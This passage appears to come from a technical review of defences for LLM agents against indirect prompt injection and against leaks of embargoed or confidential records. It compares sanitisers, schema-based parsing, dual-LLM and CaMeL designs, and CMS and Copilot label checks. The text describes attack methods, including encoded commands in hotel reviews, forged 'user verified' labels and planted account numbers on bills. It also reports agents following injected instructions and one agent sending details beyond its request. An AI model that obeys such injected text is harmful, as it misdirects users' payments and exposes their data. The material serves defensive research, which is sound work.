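With a GPT-4o agent, DataFilter reduced AgentDojo's two strongest attacks from about 42% to 0.2% or less. Averaged over three benchmarks, using the strongest attack on each, the success rate was 2.2%, compared with 5.9% for a reconstruction of PromptArmor. The average loss of utility was 1.0 percentage point, against 4.1 for PromptArmor. These attacks included wording that the model had not seen in training, but Wang and colleagues left out attacks that use optimisation to search for effective text. (Ma and colleagues have since tested DataFilter against an attacker who adapts.)

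### Attention and sentence relations

The remaining methods use a model to measure the text and ordinary code to cut it. One injected sentence is easy to miss in a long document. *PISanitizer* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes it stand out by telling a model to follow any instructions it finds.

The model produces one token in reply. PISanitizer then measures the attention from that token to each part of the document, grouping neighbouring tokens because an instruction is usually a continuous passage. It removes the passages that receive the most attention. The model's reply never reaches the agent, so it doesn't matter that the model started following the attacker's instruction.

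This creates a trade-off for the attacker, because a more compelling instruction should draw more attention and so be easier to find. Geng and colleagues report attack success rates close to zero and take about 1.8 seconds to process a document of several thousand tokens. The method needs access to the internals of the model used to measure attention, but that can be a small open model even when the agent runs on a closed one such as GPT-5.

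*A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (Datta, Umble and colleagues, 2026) describes SONAR, a system that uses a classifier instead of a text-generating model. The classifier is trained for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither. For instance, "The supplier has received the money" contradicts "The bill is still unpaid", while "The office is in Leeds" neither supports nor contradicts it.

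SONAR scores the sentences of a document against the user's request and against their neighbours. It treats the sentences as points in a network, linked by these scores. Starting from sentences that clearly don't fit the request, it removes them along with closely related sentences nearby. Removing the related sentences is meant to catch the whole of a command that an attacker may have spread over several sentences, some of them innocent on their own.

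Datta and colleagues report that attacks almost never succeeded against their defence and that it outperformed nine others. The classifier only produces scores, so it can't carry out a command. An attacker can still search for wording that gets a good score, and the researchers included an attack of this kind in their tests.

These methods all process every result, whereas CausalArmor cleans results only when outside text is driving a sensitive action. This should leave most harmless text untouched and save the work of rewriting it. But an attack that only distorts a summary would not trigger the cleaning, because it involves no sensitive action. Outside text also legitimately influences some sensitive actions, such as paying a bill, so cleaning could be triggered when there is no attack.

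The table compares the methods that clean every result.

| Method | What it examines | What it removes | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitizer | The user's task and the tool result | Whatever a prompted model leaves out of its new copy | AgentDojo attacks fell from 57.69% to 0%; 30% succeeded in the three-stage test |
| PromptArmor | The tool result, with the user's task as possible context | Words that a prompted model copies out as an injection | 0–0.47% on AgentDojo with GPT-4o or later; 75.5% in the three-stage test |
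| DataFilter | The user's task and the tool result, field by field for JSON | Whatever a trained model leaves out of its copy | 2.2% on average over three benchmarks |
| PISanitizer | The document, with an order to follow any instructions in it | Passages that draw the most attention | Close to 0% |
| SONAR | The user's request and each sentence of the document | Sentences that don't fit the request, and related neighbours | Close to 0% |

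The results in the last column come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Baselines can differ widely even on the same benchmark. On InjecAgent's basic attack, an undefended GPT-4o followed 34.4% of injections in tests by Wang and colleagues and 8.3% in tests by Bhagwatkar and colleagues, who used a version of the model released three months later.

### The rewriting model reads the attack too

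A sanitiser built on a language model has to process the attacker's text, so injections that work on the agent can also work on the sanitiser. Datta and colleagues cite paraphrasing, an early defence in which a model rewords the data to disrupt any commands in it. The paraphrasing model often carried out the injected task itself.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues hid a standard AgentDojo command in a hotel's reviews by encoding it in characters that rarely appear online. The Sanitizer decoded the command and wrote it into the clean copy in plain English, even though it labelled the result unsafe and reported that it had removed the characters because they might conceal something. The agent then booked a hotel that the user had not asked for. The Sanitizer caught most of the other encodings the researchers tried. Decoding or removing unusual characters beforehand would make this kind of failure less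 likely.

In another successful attack, a web page contained a decoy and a real command with a label claiming the user had verified it. The Sanitizer removed the decoy but kept the real command because it accepted the label. Nothing in a public web page can prove that it came from the user, so a rule in ordinary code could have rejected the claim without judging its wording.

The Sanitizer has no tools, which limits the damage an attacker can do by taking it over. It can't make a payment or send an email, so the attacker still has to persuade the agent to do so. But the attacker would control the text the agent reads, and could change the account number on a bill without leaving any command for the agent to notice.

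PromptArmor, PISanitizer and SONAR only delete text from the original, so they can't add words. An operator could impose the same limit on a rewriting model with a short program that checks whether every word of the new copy appears in the original, in the same order. This check would have caught the decoded command and the famous hotels that the Minimizer substituted for real ones. It would not catch a model that deletes too much or leaves an attack in place.

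### When the task depends on instructions in the content

Some tool results are full of instructions that the agent needs. AgentDojo includes an email listing things to do that week, and a filter that removed every imperative sentence would leave it almost empty. Wang and colleagues use this example to explain why DataFilter receives the user's task. It is prompted to remove commands, requests and even questions, but to keep content that supports what the user wants.

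A sanitizer that is given the user's task can still remove legitimate text. Bhagwatkar and colleagues report that their Sanitizer produced no false positives on AgentDojo, but they also show two clean results that it marked as unsafe. One was a car rental bill with an ordinary request to pay by bank transfer. The other was the user's own account number. The user had asked the agent to update a standing order to a new landlord, and the Sanitizer deleted the number because it did not match the landlord's. The prompt in these examples encouraged more suspicion than the standard one and specifically warned that the content might request unnecessary actions, so a slight change to the prompt can evidently change what the Sanitizer treats as an attack.

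Installation guides are harder still to sanitise. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to install a program by following its online guide. Almost every line is a command from a stranger, and the agent has to run most of them. If an attacker adds a line that downloads a second program, it looks like another step. The Sanitizer is meant to remove requests unrelated to the task, so it may leave this one in because it appears related. A stricter rule might remove the line, but it would probably remove some genuine steps too, which could leave the program half-installed.

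PISanitizer seems especially unsuited to such a guide, because Geng and colleagues assume that the content an agent works on is data and generally contains no instructions. A model told to follow any instructions in the guide would presumably attend to the genuine steps, and PISanitizer would then remove them. SONAR compares sentences with the user's request, so it is probably more likely to keep those steps, but also to keep a hostile step that fits in with them.

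The text of an installation guide may not contain enough information to distinguish injected instructions from genuine ones. A person installing the program might compare the guide with an earlier version, or check whether the download comes from the developer's own site. A sanitiser that receives only the task and the tool result can do neither. A firewall can reduce the problem for a bill by extracting a few fixed fields, such as the payee and the amount, but an installation guide is useful only if the agent can read its instructions.

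## Passing on only the fields the task needs

A sanitiser searches the whole tool result for content to remove. The developer can instead specify in advance which values the agent needs, and the firewall passes on only those, so it doesn't have to recognise an attack.

Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, give two reasons why passing on only the needed fields should work against injected commands. First, tools usually return more than the agent needs. An agent that wants an email address may get a whole contact record, including a comments field where an attacker can write. Second, the values the agent needs tend to have a predictable form, which an injected command seldom fits. For example, a date has a day, a month and a year, and an age lies between 0 and 120.

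### One bill, field by field

Suppose a user asks the banking agent to pay a plumber's bill. The file contains a letterhead, a list of work done, payment details and a notes section, where someone has added a sentence asking for a second transfer. The developer has declared four fields:

| Field | Type | Permitted values | Value in this bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payee | Choice from a list | The user's saved suppliers | Harlow Plumbing |
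| Account number | Digits | Exactly eight | 20418837 |
| Amount | Number with two decimals | £0.01 to £500.00 | £148.50 |
| Due date | Date | Today to 90 days from now | 30 October |

A language model reads the bill and fills in the fields, because suppliers lay out their bills in too many ways for fixed rules to cover. Ordinary code then checks each value and passes only the four values to the agent. The sentence in the notes has no field to go in, so the agent never reads it. The sentence might make the extracting model write a command in the amount field, but the code would reject it because a command is not a number.

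The attacker could instead leave the notes alone and replace the account number with their own. That number has eight digits, so it passes. An amount of £418.50 would pass too. As with other false facts, the firewall can only catch the change by using a trusted record, in this case the number saved for Harlow Plumbing. A new supplier has no saved number, so the firewall should hold the bill for review.

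The check therefore guarantees that every value the agent reads belongs to a set the developer declared, but the value may still be false or not appear in the bill at all. The size of the set limits how much an attacker can convey. A choice among n values carries at most log₂ n bits, so an amount chosen from the 50,000 permitted carries at most about 16 bits. A free-text field of 200 printable characters can carry about 1,300 bits, enough for a command.

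### Tool Result Parsing

In the bill example, a developer wrote the list of fields. Yu and colleagues have the agent's model write it before each tool call, so one agent can handle many kinds of result. Their first module, ParseData, prompts the model to specify the expected data, its required format and any logical limits. When the result arrives, the model extracts the smallest set of data that meets this description, and only that set enters the context.

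Parsing helps little when the agent needs a long piece of text, such as an email it has to summarise. The second module, CheckTool, handles this case by giving the text to a model and checking whether the model tries to call a tool. If the model does, CheckTool either rejects the text or prompts the model to remove whatever triggered the call.

Yu and colleagues tested the two modules on AgentDojo with three open-weight models. The table shows the results for ParseData followed by CheckTool against the strongest of three static attacks.

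| Model | Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | None | 61.9% | 56.3% | 26.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Both modules | 48.5% | 52.4% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | None | 49.5% | 35.1% | 22.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Both modules | 28.9% | 26.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 32B | None | 83.5% | 66.0% | 29.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | Both modules | 45.4% | 47.4% | 0.1% |

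Attacks almost disappeared, but Qwen3 also lost nearly half its benign utility. Much of that loss came from CheckTool, which often mistook ordinary data for a trigger and deleted it. Qwen3 completed 42.3% of tasks with CheckTool alone and 63.9% with ParseData alone, rising to 72.2% when ParseData could also read the earlier conversation. That last version reduced the average success rate across the three attacks to about 0.9%, from about 13.8% with no defence. For a capable model, parsing alone may therefore be the better choice. The weaker Llama's benign utility fell from 38.1% to 25.8% when it had the whole conversation to read.

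ParseData gives a weaker guarantee than the bill's four fields, because a language model both writes the description and applies it. If the model copies a command into its extract, no separate code rejects it. With ParseData alone, gpt-oss-120b followed 4.5% of the strongest attacks.

Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that their defence does not stop false facts, such as a planted email address that redirects a payment.

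### Translating messages into a fixed format

Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025), in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, use ordinary code for the final check. They study assistants that negotiate with other companies' agents, for instance to plan a trip. The other agent may use false urgency or sales pressure, and much of what it writes looks like normal business. Their Language Converter Firewall processes each incoming message in three stages:

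1. A model translates the message into a format made for the task. For travel, the fields include destination, room type, star rating and price per night. There is no field for general messages or requests.
2. Code deletes any field that is not in the format and checks the others. It compares a room type with a list, for example, and checks that a price is a number in the permitted range.
3. Code replaces names that no list could cover with identifiers. A hotel whose name is a command reaches the assistant as "hotel_3". When the assistant replies, the code puts the real name back.

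An attacker can still fool the model in the first stage, but whatever that model writes has to pass the second stage. The code runs in less than a millisecond, so nearly all the added time and cost come from the one extra model call per message.

Abdelnabi and colleagues had a model derive the formats from harmless conversations, and it produced between 112 and 217 fields for each of three subject areas. They left out attack conversations because the model might have learned from them to include fields that no legitimate booking needs, such as a full medical history.

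A second firewall limits the information about the user that the assistant receives, for example by replacing a home address with "the Paris area". The table shows how both firewalls affected attempts to manipulate the assistant in the travel tests. Coverage is the share of the task's required parts that the assistant completed.

| Model | Attack success rate, without → with | Coverage, without → with |
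|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.4% → 1.1% | 94.3% → 98.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% → 2.3% | 90.3% → 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.0% → 1.2% | 78.9% → 91.1% |
| GPT-5 | 55.3% → 3.3% | 95.4% → 97.0% |

The Language Converter accounted for most of this reduction. On its own, it lowered GPT-5's rate to 1.1%, which differs from 3.3% by less than the margin of error. Unlike Tool Result Parsing, the firewalls interfered little with useful work, probably because travel booking consists largely of dates, prices and choices from a list. Abdelnabi and colleagues expect more difficulty in areas such as programming, where more fields would have to hold free text.

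About three-quarters of the manipulations that still succeeded were upselling, mostly in insurance. The other agent offered a genuine product in the correct format, and the assistant accepted it although the user did not need it. In the rest, the assistant made a mistake on its own, such as emailing holiday details to a manager when asked only to say that the user was unavailable.

A dishonest agent can also fill the fields with invented prices and ratings. Abdelnabi and colleagues concede that their firewall may make the fraud harder to notice, because it removes the pushy language that might have raised suspicion. They suggest comparing numbers with a trusted source and flagging implausible offers, such as a five-star hotel in central Paris for €30 a night.

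### Output schemas in MCP

Many agents already receive a description of what each tool returns. Under the July 2026 revision of MCP, a tool's developer can declare an output schema, which lists the fields of a result and their types. If a tool has a schema, the server must return structured results that match it, and the client, which is the software on the agent's side, "should" check that they do (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026). In technical standards, "should" means a strong recommendation, not a requirement. The June 2025 revision contained the same two rules (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

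A client that skips the check relies on the server to follow the rules, and a hostile server won't. Checking a result against the schema protects the agent only as far as the schema restricts the values. In the specification's example, a weather report has a temperature, a humidity and a text field for conditions. A command in the conditions field would pass the check because it is text. A developer could prevent this by limiting the field to set values such as "sunny" and "cloudy". According to the changelog of the Model Context Protocol (2026), schemas may now use any keyword of JSON Schema, the standard language for writing them, including keywords for lists of permitted values, numerical limits and text patterns.

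Two other rules let text reach the model outside the schema. To support older clients, a tool that returns structured data should also return it as plain text. The two versions can differ. In one of the specification's examples, the structured version is a list of user records and the text version is an English sentence about them. If a client checks only the structured version but gives the model the text, the model reads unchecked content. The specification also recommends passing error messages to the model so that it can correct its call, but an attacker who controls the server can put any text in those messages.

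Schemas are also optional. *MCP tool results · server-side field-emission survey*, which examined the code of 22 open-source servers in June 2026, found that GitHub's server declared no output schema for any of its tools. An operator who wants this kind of firewall will often have to write the schemas. They should probably do so even when the server supplies its own, because the server's developer doesn't know what a particular agent needs.

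### The quarantined reader

Some tasks need more judgement than copying four values from a bill. In 2023, the software developer Simon Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern, which splits the agent into two models. A privileged model plans the work and calls the tools without ever reading outside content, which is left to a quarantined model that can't call any tools.

In Willison's version, the privileged model can't read the quarantined model's answers either. It receives only a named variable that stands for each answer. For example, it can tell the runtime to show the user the contents of "summary 1" without learning what they are. This is enough for summarising an email, but the privileged model can't choose its next step based on an answer's contents.

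In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let the quarantined model send back four types of value: whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false answers and choices from a fixed list. None of these can contain a sentence written by the attacker. A long list of numbers could encode one, so Jacob and colleagues also limit the length of lists.

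They built three agents to test this:

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, ordinary → split | Attack success rate, ordinary → split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% → 22.4% | 31.7% → 0% |
| Arranging meetings | GPT-4o | 90.0% → 91.0% | 63.0% → 0% |
| Fixing software bugs | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% → 45.0% | 98.9% → 0% |

Restricting the fields didn't hurt the meeting agent's performance, because it needed only a list of free time slots from each email. The bug-fixing agent, however, succeeded a third less often. Its quarantined model read the bug report and passed on only the category of bug, an estimate of how large the fix would be, and the file and line numbers of suspicious code. These fields leave out the report's explanation, which often matters for finding the fix.

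For the shopping agent, the quarantined model replaced each customer review with two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supported the product and one for its relevance. The agent used the median of each score, so a single fake review could hardly affect the result for a product with many reviews, though a seller who posted dozens could change it. The agent still read the rest of the product page directly, so the 0% applies only to commands in reviews. A seller could have put a command in the product description instead.

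Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, uses a formal model of agents to describe the pattern's limits. If a trusted planner has fixed the steps before any model reads outside content, an injection can't add a tool call and can only corrupt an answer. But the attacker may control that answer completely, and it can depend on everything the quarantined model received, including secrets. Suppose the quarantined model gets a stranger's email and the user's calendar, and writes a reply that the planner sends. An injection in the email could make the model copy the calendar into the reply without adding a step to the plan. A quarantined model should therefore receive only the document it has to read and any private data the question requires.

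### CaMeL and the origin of values

CaMeL, published in 2025 by a team that included AgentDojo's lead author, adds a record of where each value came from. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, describe it as a refinement of the dual-LLM pattern in which the privileged model writes a program. For the plumber's bill, it would work roughly like this:

1. The privileged model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program that opens the file, asks the quarantined model for the account number and the amount, and makes a payment.
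2. A restricted interpreter runs the program. It attaches a label to each value that records its source and who may see it.
3. The quarantined model reads the bill and returns the two values. Both carry a label showing that they came from the bill.
4. Before the payment, the interpreter compares the labels with a policy for the payment tool. The policy might require, for example, that an account number come from the user or from the list of saved suppliers.

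The attacker's account number passed the type check because it had eight digits, but the policy blocks it because it came from the bill. A system can also use labels to stop private data from leaving the company, for instance by blocking an email that would send a bank balance to an outside address.

However, a label records only where a value came from. The plumber's real account number also came from the bill, so the policy blocks it too. The operator can refuse the payment, ask the user to confirm it or allow account numbers from bills, but the last option lets the attacker's number through again. Garby and colleagues report that turning on the policy checks halved CaMeL's utility on AgentDojo's banking tasks, many of which need details from a file.

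*SecureClaw (2026)* reports a test of CaMeL's released code on all of AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded. The agent completed 31.0% of tasks under attack and 29 of 97 tasks (29.9%) when not under attack. The researchers were comparing CaMeL with their own system, which completed 59 of the 97 tasks, and they had to adapt CaMeL's code to their test set-up. CaMeL might do better if other researchers tested it.

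More precise policies can recover some of the loss. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems (2026)* compares two policies on AgentDojo, each added to one of the benchmark's built-in defences. The first comes from FIDES, another system that labels values by origin. The second sets a separate rule for each argument of each tool, so it can apply a strict rule to a payment's recipient and a lenient one to its reference line.

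| Policy | Benign utility | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in defence only | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| With the FIDES policy | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| With rules for each argument | 62.5% | 0.9% |

Somebody has to write those rules for every tool, and a rule that is too lenient about one argument gives an attacker an opening.

The tracking can also have gaps. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL labels a variable as secret when a secret causes the program to change it, but not when a secret causes the program to leave it unchanged, even though the unchanged value can reveal just as much. They also point out that ordinary software outside the interpreter restarts a program after a failure. Whether a policy blocked the program can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated restarts can reveal the rest.

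Garby and colleagues run their agent on an interpreter and give a computer-checked proof that its tracking is sound. On the banking tasks, the agent completed about as many as CaMeL with its policies turned off, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. A program can treat an outside value as trusted only through an explicit step, which a reviewer can find and question.

### Why summaries reopen the channel

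Every design in this group loses its main protection when the agent reads free text from the quarantined side, most commonly a summary. *ORBIT (2026)* describes a dual-LLM defence in which the quarantined model summarises outside content and the privileged model reads the summary. The quarantined model is instructed to leave out long quotations, untrusted web addresses and anything that resembles a directive. It may fail to follow that instruction once it has read the attacker's text, as may a sanitiser that rewrites tool results freely.

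If the summary is labelled as coming from an outside email, a policy can still prevent it from determining who receives a payment. But the summary may influence anything the privileged model writes after reading it, so a careful system has to give all of that output the same label. To avoid this, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control (2025)*, the paper on FIDES, has the planner keep less trusted data in variables and ask a quarantined model about them, with answers limited to the types the planner expects.

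A developer can often avoid passing the summary to the agent. If only the user needs it, the runtime can display it directly. If the agent needs one fact from an email, such as whether the sender accepts a proposed time, a true-or-false answer is enough.

Neither solution works for the installation guide, where the agent has to follow steps that a stranger wrote. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too (2026)* identifies this as a kind of task the dual-LLM pattern can't handle, because the privileged model can't plan the steps without reading the untrusted text they are in. An operator who still wants the agent to follow the guide has to let the text in and restrict what the agent can do next. Dongol proves that a single-call injection can't cause an additional leak if, before the agent first reads outside content, the runtime permanently withdraws every tool the injection could use. That would suit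 an agent that only has to explain the guide, but one that has to install the program still needs the tool that runs commands.

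## Release-status checks: keeping drafts, restricted records and unapproved tools from the model

The embargoed quarterly results from the earlier example would pass every check described so far. They contain no hidden text or commands, and a schema with a field for profit would extract the correct figure. To keep them from the shareholder until Thursday, the firewall has to look up the document's status and the shareholder's rights.

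### What the check needs to know

A release-status check has five inputs, and software companies use different names for them.

| Input | What it records | Names in use |
|---|---|---|
| State | How far the record has got through editing and approval | Publication state, status, moderation state |
| Release time | The earliest moment at which readers may see it | Embargo, scheduled publication |
| Label | How sensitive the content is, such as Public or Confidential | Sensitivity label, classification |
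| Version | The exact text that somebody approved | Approved version, published version, snapshot |
| Reader's rights | Which records and labels this person may read | Permissions, access list |

Release-status settings that seem equivalent can return different records. Strapi, an open-source content system, once had a setting called "publicationState", and its value "preview" returned drafts and published entries together. According to Strapi's *publication state removed*, version 5 replaced it with "status", whose value "draft" returns only the draft version of each document.

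The reader is whoever will see the agent's output, which may not be the account the agent logs in with. If the agent posts its answer in a channel with 30 members, all 30 are readers, and the check should use only the rights they all share.

### A rule that withholds by default

The whole check fits in a few lines of pseudocode:

```
check(record, reader, now):
    v = record.approved_version
    if  record.state == "approved"
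    and v exists
    and v.release_time exists and v.release_time <= now
    and v.label is in reader.allowed_labels
    and record.id is in reader.allowed_records:
        return v
    return nothing
```

A record passes only if it meets every condition. A missing state is not equal to "approved" and a missing label is not on the reader's list, so the rule withholds incomplete records without a special case. A failed lookup should also cause the record to be withheld, for instance when the database of access rights doesn't respond.

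Suppose the shareholder's question on Tuesday brings up five records. Shareholders may read anything with the label Public.

| Record | State | Release time | Label | What the model reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement of a new warehouse | Approved | Last Monday | Public | The announcement |
| Quarterly results | Approved | Thursday, 7 a.m. | Public | Nothing until Thursday |
| Returns policy, with unpublished edits | Approved | 3 March | Public | The version approved in March, without the edits |
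| Directors' briefing on a merger | Approved | Last week | Confidential | Nothing |
| Delivery FAQ from an old website | Missing | Missing | Missing | Nothing |

The returns policy shows why the rule gives a version instead of a yes or no. If the check only confirmed that the article was published, the tool could still pass on the newest text, including unpublished edits. Sometimes the published version contains a mistake that an editor is correcting. In Sanity's *Why is my GROQ query not filtering out draft articles?* (2022), a user of the content system Sanity wanted to remove articles from a list entirely while they had unpublished edits. Under the rule above, an editor has to withdraw the article to stop the agent from quoting the mistake before the correction is published.

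The delivery FAQ is probably harmless, and withholding it makes the agent less helpful. A company with thousands of old records may have to assign states in bulk before an agent can use its archive. The firewall can log records it withheld for missing data separately from those it withheld on purpose, so that an editor can find and fix the incomplete ones.

The operator also has to decide what to tell the agent about a withheld record. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test with a confidential email about an invented "Project Bunny". Microsoft's Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content. That answer is useful to an employee who is allowed to know that the email exists. But telling a shareholder that the agent has found a merger briefing it can't share would reveal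 the merger. For outside readers, the firewall should return the same result for a withheld record as for one that doesn't exist.

### Drafts in Strapi and Sanity

Content systems supply records to websites, apps and agents' tools through an API, an interface for other programs. According to Strapi's *REST API* documentation, a request to read records returns published versions unless it includes the setting "status=draft". The same setting applies to linked records, so if a published restaurant page links to an unpublished category, Strapi leaves the category out.

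Every draft that Strapi returns has an empty "publishedAt" field, even if a published version of the same document exists. As a second check, a firewall can withhold any record, including a linked one, that arrives with this field empty.

The default is riskier for an agent that can also edit records, because Strapi publishes a changed record immediately unless the request includes "status=draft". If an agent omits this setting when correcting a spelling mistake in an article with unfinished edits, Strapi will publish those edits too.

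Code that runs inside Strapi can use another interface with the opposite default. According to Strapi's *Document Service API* documentation, a request with no status returns drafts. A developer who tests an agent's tool through the REST API and later moves it into Strapi's own code could therefore start exposing drafts without changing any setting. Any second route to the same record can create this problem, which is a reason to check each record after it arrives as well as when the tool requests it.

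A related problem appears in a support thread from Sanity (2022), where a user reported that unpublished data was causing trouble in a live product. According to the replies, queries sent with an access token, a credential that proves what a program may read, returned drafts as well as published documents, so the user had to filter out records whose IDs began with "drafts." or stop sending the token.

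According to Sanity's *Perspectives for Content Lake*, queries now return only published content by default, starting with API version 2025-02-19. Each program chooses its API version, so a tool that uses an older version and sends a token can still receive drafts.

The documentation illustrates the settings with three authors. Ursula Le Guin has a published entry and a draft that changes the name to Ursula K. Le Guin. Stephen King has only a draft, and Terry Pratchett has only a published entry. The "published" setting returns Ursula Le Guin and Terry Pratchett. The old default, "raw", returns all four documents, and only an ID prefix distinguishes the drafts.

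The filter that users learned in 2022 is no longer enough for "raw" queries. Sanity's *Content Releases APIs and new perspective defaults* (2025) introduced a new kind of unpublished document, which belongs to a planned release and has an ID beginning with "versions." A tool that excludes only drafts would pass these on. A list of excluded states can go out of date when the system adds a new state, but a rule that passes only approved versions needs no change.

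Sanity's *Imported documents not showing without token, but manually created ones work* explains that documents whose IDs contain a dot, which include all drafts and release versions, are private and appear only in queries that send a token. If an agent answers questions from public content, it is often safest to query without a token, because a mistake in the agent's other settings then can't give it a draft. An agent that needs private records should use the reader's own access rights where possible, because a shared token that can read everything gives the agent the same access whether the reader is a director or a stranger.

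### Approving text before it enters the system prompt

Drupal, another open-source content system, has a module called AI Context for text that a site's owners want to give their agents. According to Drupal's *Content Moderation* documentation, each item is a draft, published or archived, and only published items enter the agents' system prompts. Every save creates a new revision that records who changed what. Owners can also schedule an item to go live or retire on a given date.

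Approval matters more here than for an ordinary web page, because a model treats text in the system prompt as having the operator's authority. A careless or hostile sentence in such an item would reach every agent that uses it, and content firewalls don't scan the system prompt.

The module also withholds items in unfamiliar states by default. When a site moves its items from an older workflow, the update changes any unrecognised state to Draft and logs the change. But the workflow has no separate state for items under review. Anyone with permission to publish can edit a live item and save it as published, so items get a real review only if the site's owners give that permission to someone other than the writer.

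### Labels and the Copilot fault of early 2026

An administrator can keep material from Microsoft's Copilot assistant by writing a data loss prevention (DLP) policy that lists the sensitivity labels to exclude. Microsoft says Copilot already runs with the rights of the person asking, so it can't show people documents they aren't allowed to open. The label check adds a restriction for documents that an employee may read but the assistant may not process.

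In early 2026 this check failed for some emails. The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* prints Microsoft's full statement, which confirms that Copilot Chat could return content from emails labelled confidential that users had written and that were in their Outlook desktop Drafts and Sent Items folders. Microsoft says the fault gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see, and that it has deployed a configuration update worldwide for enterprise customers. In its service advisory of 3 February, quoted by Office 365 for IT Pros, Microsoft attributed the fault to a "code issue".

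Microsoft dated the problem to 21 January, but The Stack could not establish whether the check broke that day or customers first reported it then. Microsoft did not answer the publication's questions about whether sensitive information had leaked.

If Microsoft's account is correct, the access-rights check worked but the label check failed. The harm was probably limited, since people were seeing summaries of emails they had written themselves. But Sent Items is one of the first places anyone would look for a confidential email, and Office 365 for IT Pros points out that Microsoft could easily have tested it. Operators can test their own agents by putting a labelled item containing an invented name, such as Project Bunny, in every place the agent can search, and asking about it after each update.

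The check had known gaps even when it worked as designed. In spring 2026, Microsoft's documentation listed several kinds of content the policy did not cover, including emails sent before 2025, calendar invitations and files uploaded with a question. The policy also covered files only if they were stored in SharePoint or OneDrive, two of Microsoft's online storage services. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* explains that Copilot looked up each label by the file's online address, which a file on a laptop doesn't have. Microsoft has changed this so that the user's own software supplies the label, and Topedia's *Microsoft Purview DLP restrictions for Copilot will soon cover additional storage locations* (2026) gave June 2026 as the expected end of the rollout.

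A policy that lists labels to exclude also passes every document that has no label, which is the opposite of the rule in the pseudocode. If an administrator tightens the policy, the change can take up to four hours to reach Copilot. Excluded items can still appear in the citations under an answer, so a title can reveal restricted information even when the text is withheld.

### Copies that outlive a withdrawal

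Many agents search an index of copied passages, which is faster than reading records directly from the content system. If an editor withdraws a document at noon and the index updates overnight, the agent can still find it all afternoon. Storing the release status in the index doesn't help, since the stored status is as old as the copy. The firewall should use the record's ID to look up its current status and the reader's current rights each time a search returns the record.

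Summaries are harder to control because they combine records. Suppose an agent writes a weekly digest of ten documents, one of which is confidential. The digest needs the strictest label and the latest release time of any of its sources, and only people who are allowed to read all ten should be able to read it. If an editor withdraws one of the documents, the company has to delete or rewrite the digest. These controls are possible only if the system recorded which documents the digest came from.

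A status check controls what enters the agent's context but can't remove what the agent has already read. A withdrawn page stays in the context of a running conversation, and notes that the agent keeps between conversations can preserve it for months. An operator who withdraws something important may therefore have to end the conversations that contain it.

### Later facts on pages with earlier dates

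A page's publication date can also be a poor guide to its contents, as researchers have found when testing how well models forecast. Waiting for real events takes months, so they often ask a model about events that have already happened and limit its web search to pages from before a cutoff date. This is a release-status check that embargoes everything after the cutoff.

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested how well two search engines' date filters work. They took 393 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, retrieved about 100 pages for each, and had a model score the pages for information from after the cutoff.

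| Result | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages containing any later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page that strongly hinted at the answer or gave it | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page that gave the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The scoring model matched human judgements exactly on 76% of a sample of 134 pages, so these figures are approximate. Most mismatches were between neighbouring scores.

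The later information appeared in several ways. A database of missile tests, first published in 2017, had new entries up to 2023. An article from 2016 contained nothing new, but a box of related stories beside it mentioned a missile launch in December 2023, which answered the question. Another page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran revealed the answer because it ran to 2025 and listed no war.

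The leaks made the forecasts much more accurate. El Lahib and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. On 93 questions from 2025, the model scored 0.244 with no web pages, 0.242 with pages free of later information, and 0.108 with pages that gave strong hints or the answer. They chose questions for which at least one page gave the answer, so the average effect on an ordinary test would be smaller.

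*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a stricter filter, which adds three layers to the search engine's date limit: a model that reads each result for later information, a date limit on the agent's other tools, and a block on the sites that report how each question turned out. Some leakage can survive even careful filtering. In *OracleProto* (2026), 137 of 10,000 search results still contained a fact from after the cutoff.

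Snapshots, which are copies of pages saved before the cutoff, address the cause more directly. *OWE-Bench* (2026) reports a test in which a model predicted the outcomes of 150 questions from Polymarket, a betting market. The model beat the market's forecasts by 0.052 in Brier score when pages were filtered only by publication date, but it only matched them when it used snapshots, which suggests that its apparent advantage came from later information. Even with snapshots, 3 of 300 searches for research papers returned content that was newer than the cutoff or that nobody could date.

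A company's embargo can fail in the same way. The company's investor page may have been public since 2019, but if it has a "latest news" box, an embargoed headline can appear there. The firewall has to check the status of each record used in a page, because the page's own date and status don't show whether those records have been released.

### Why telling the model to keep a secret is not enough

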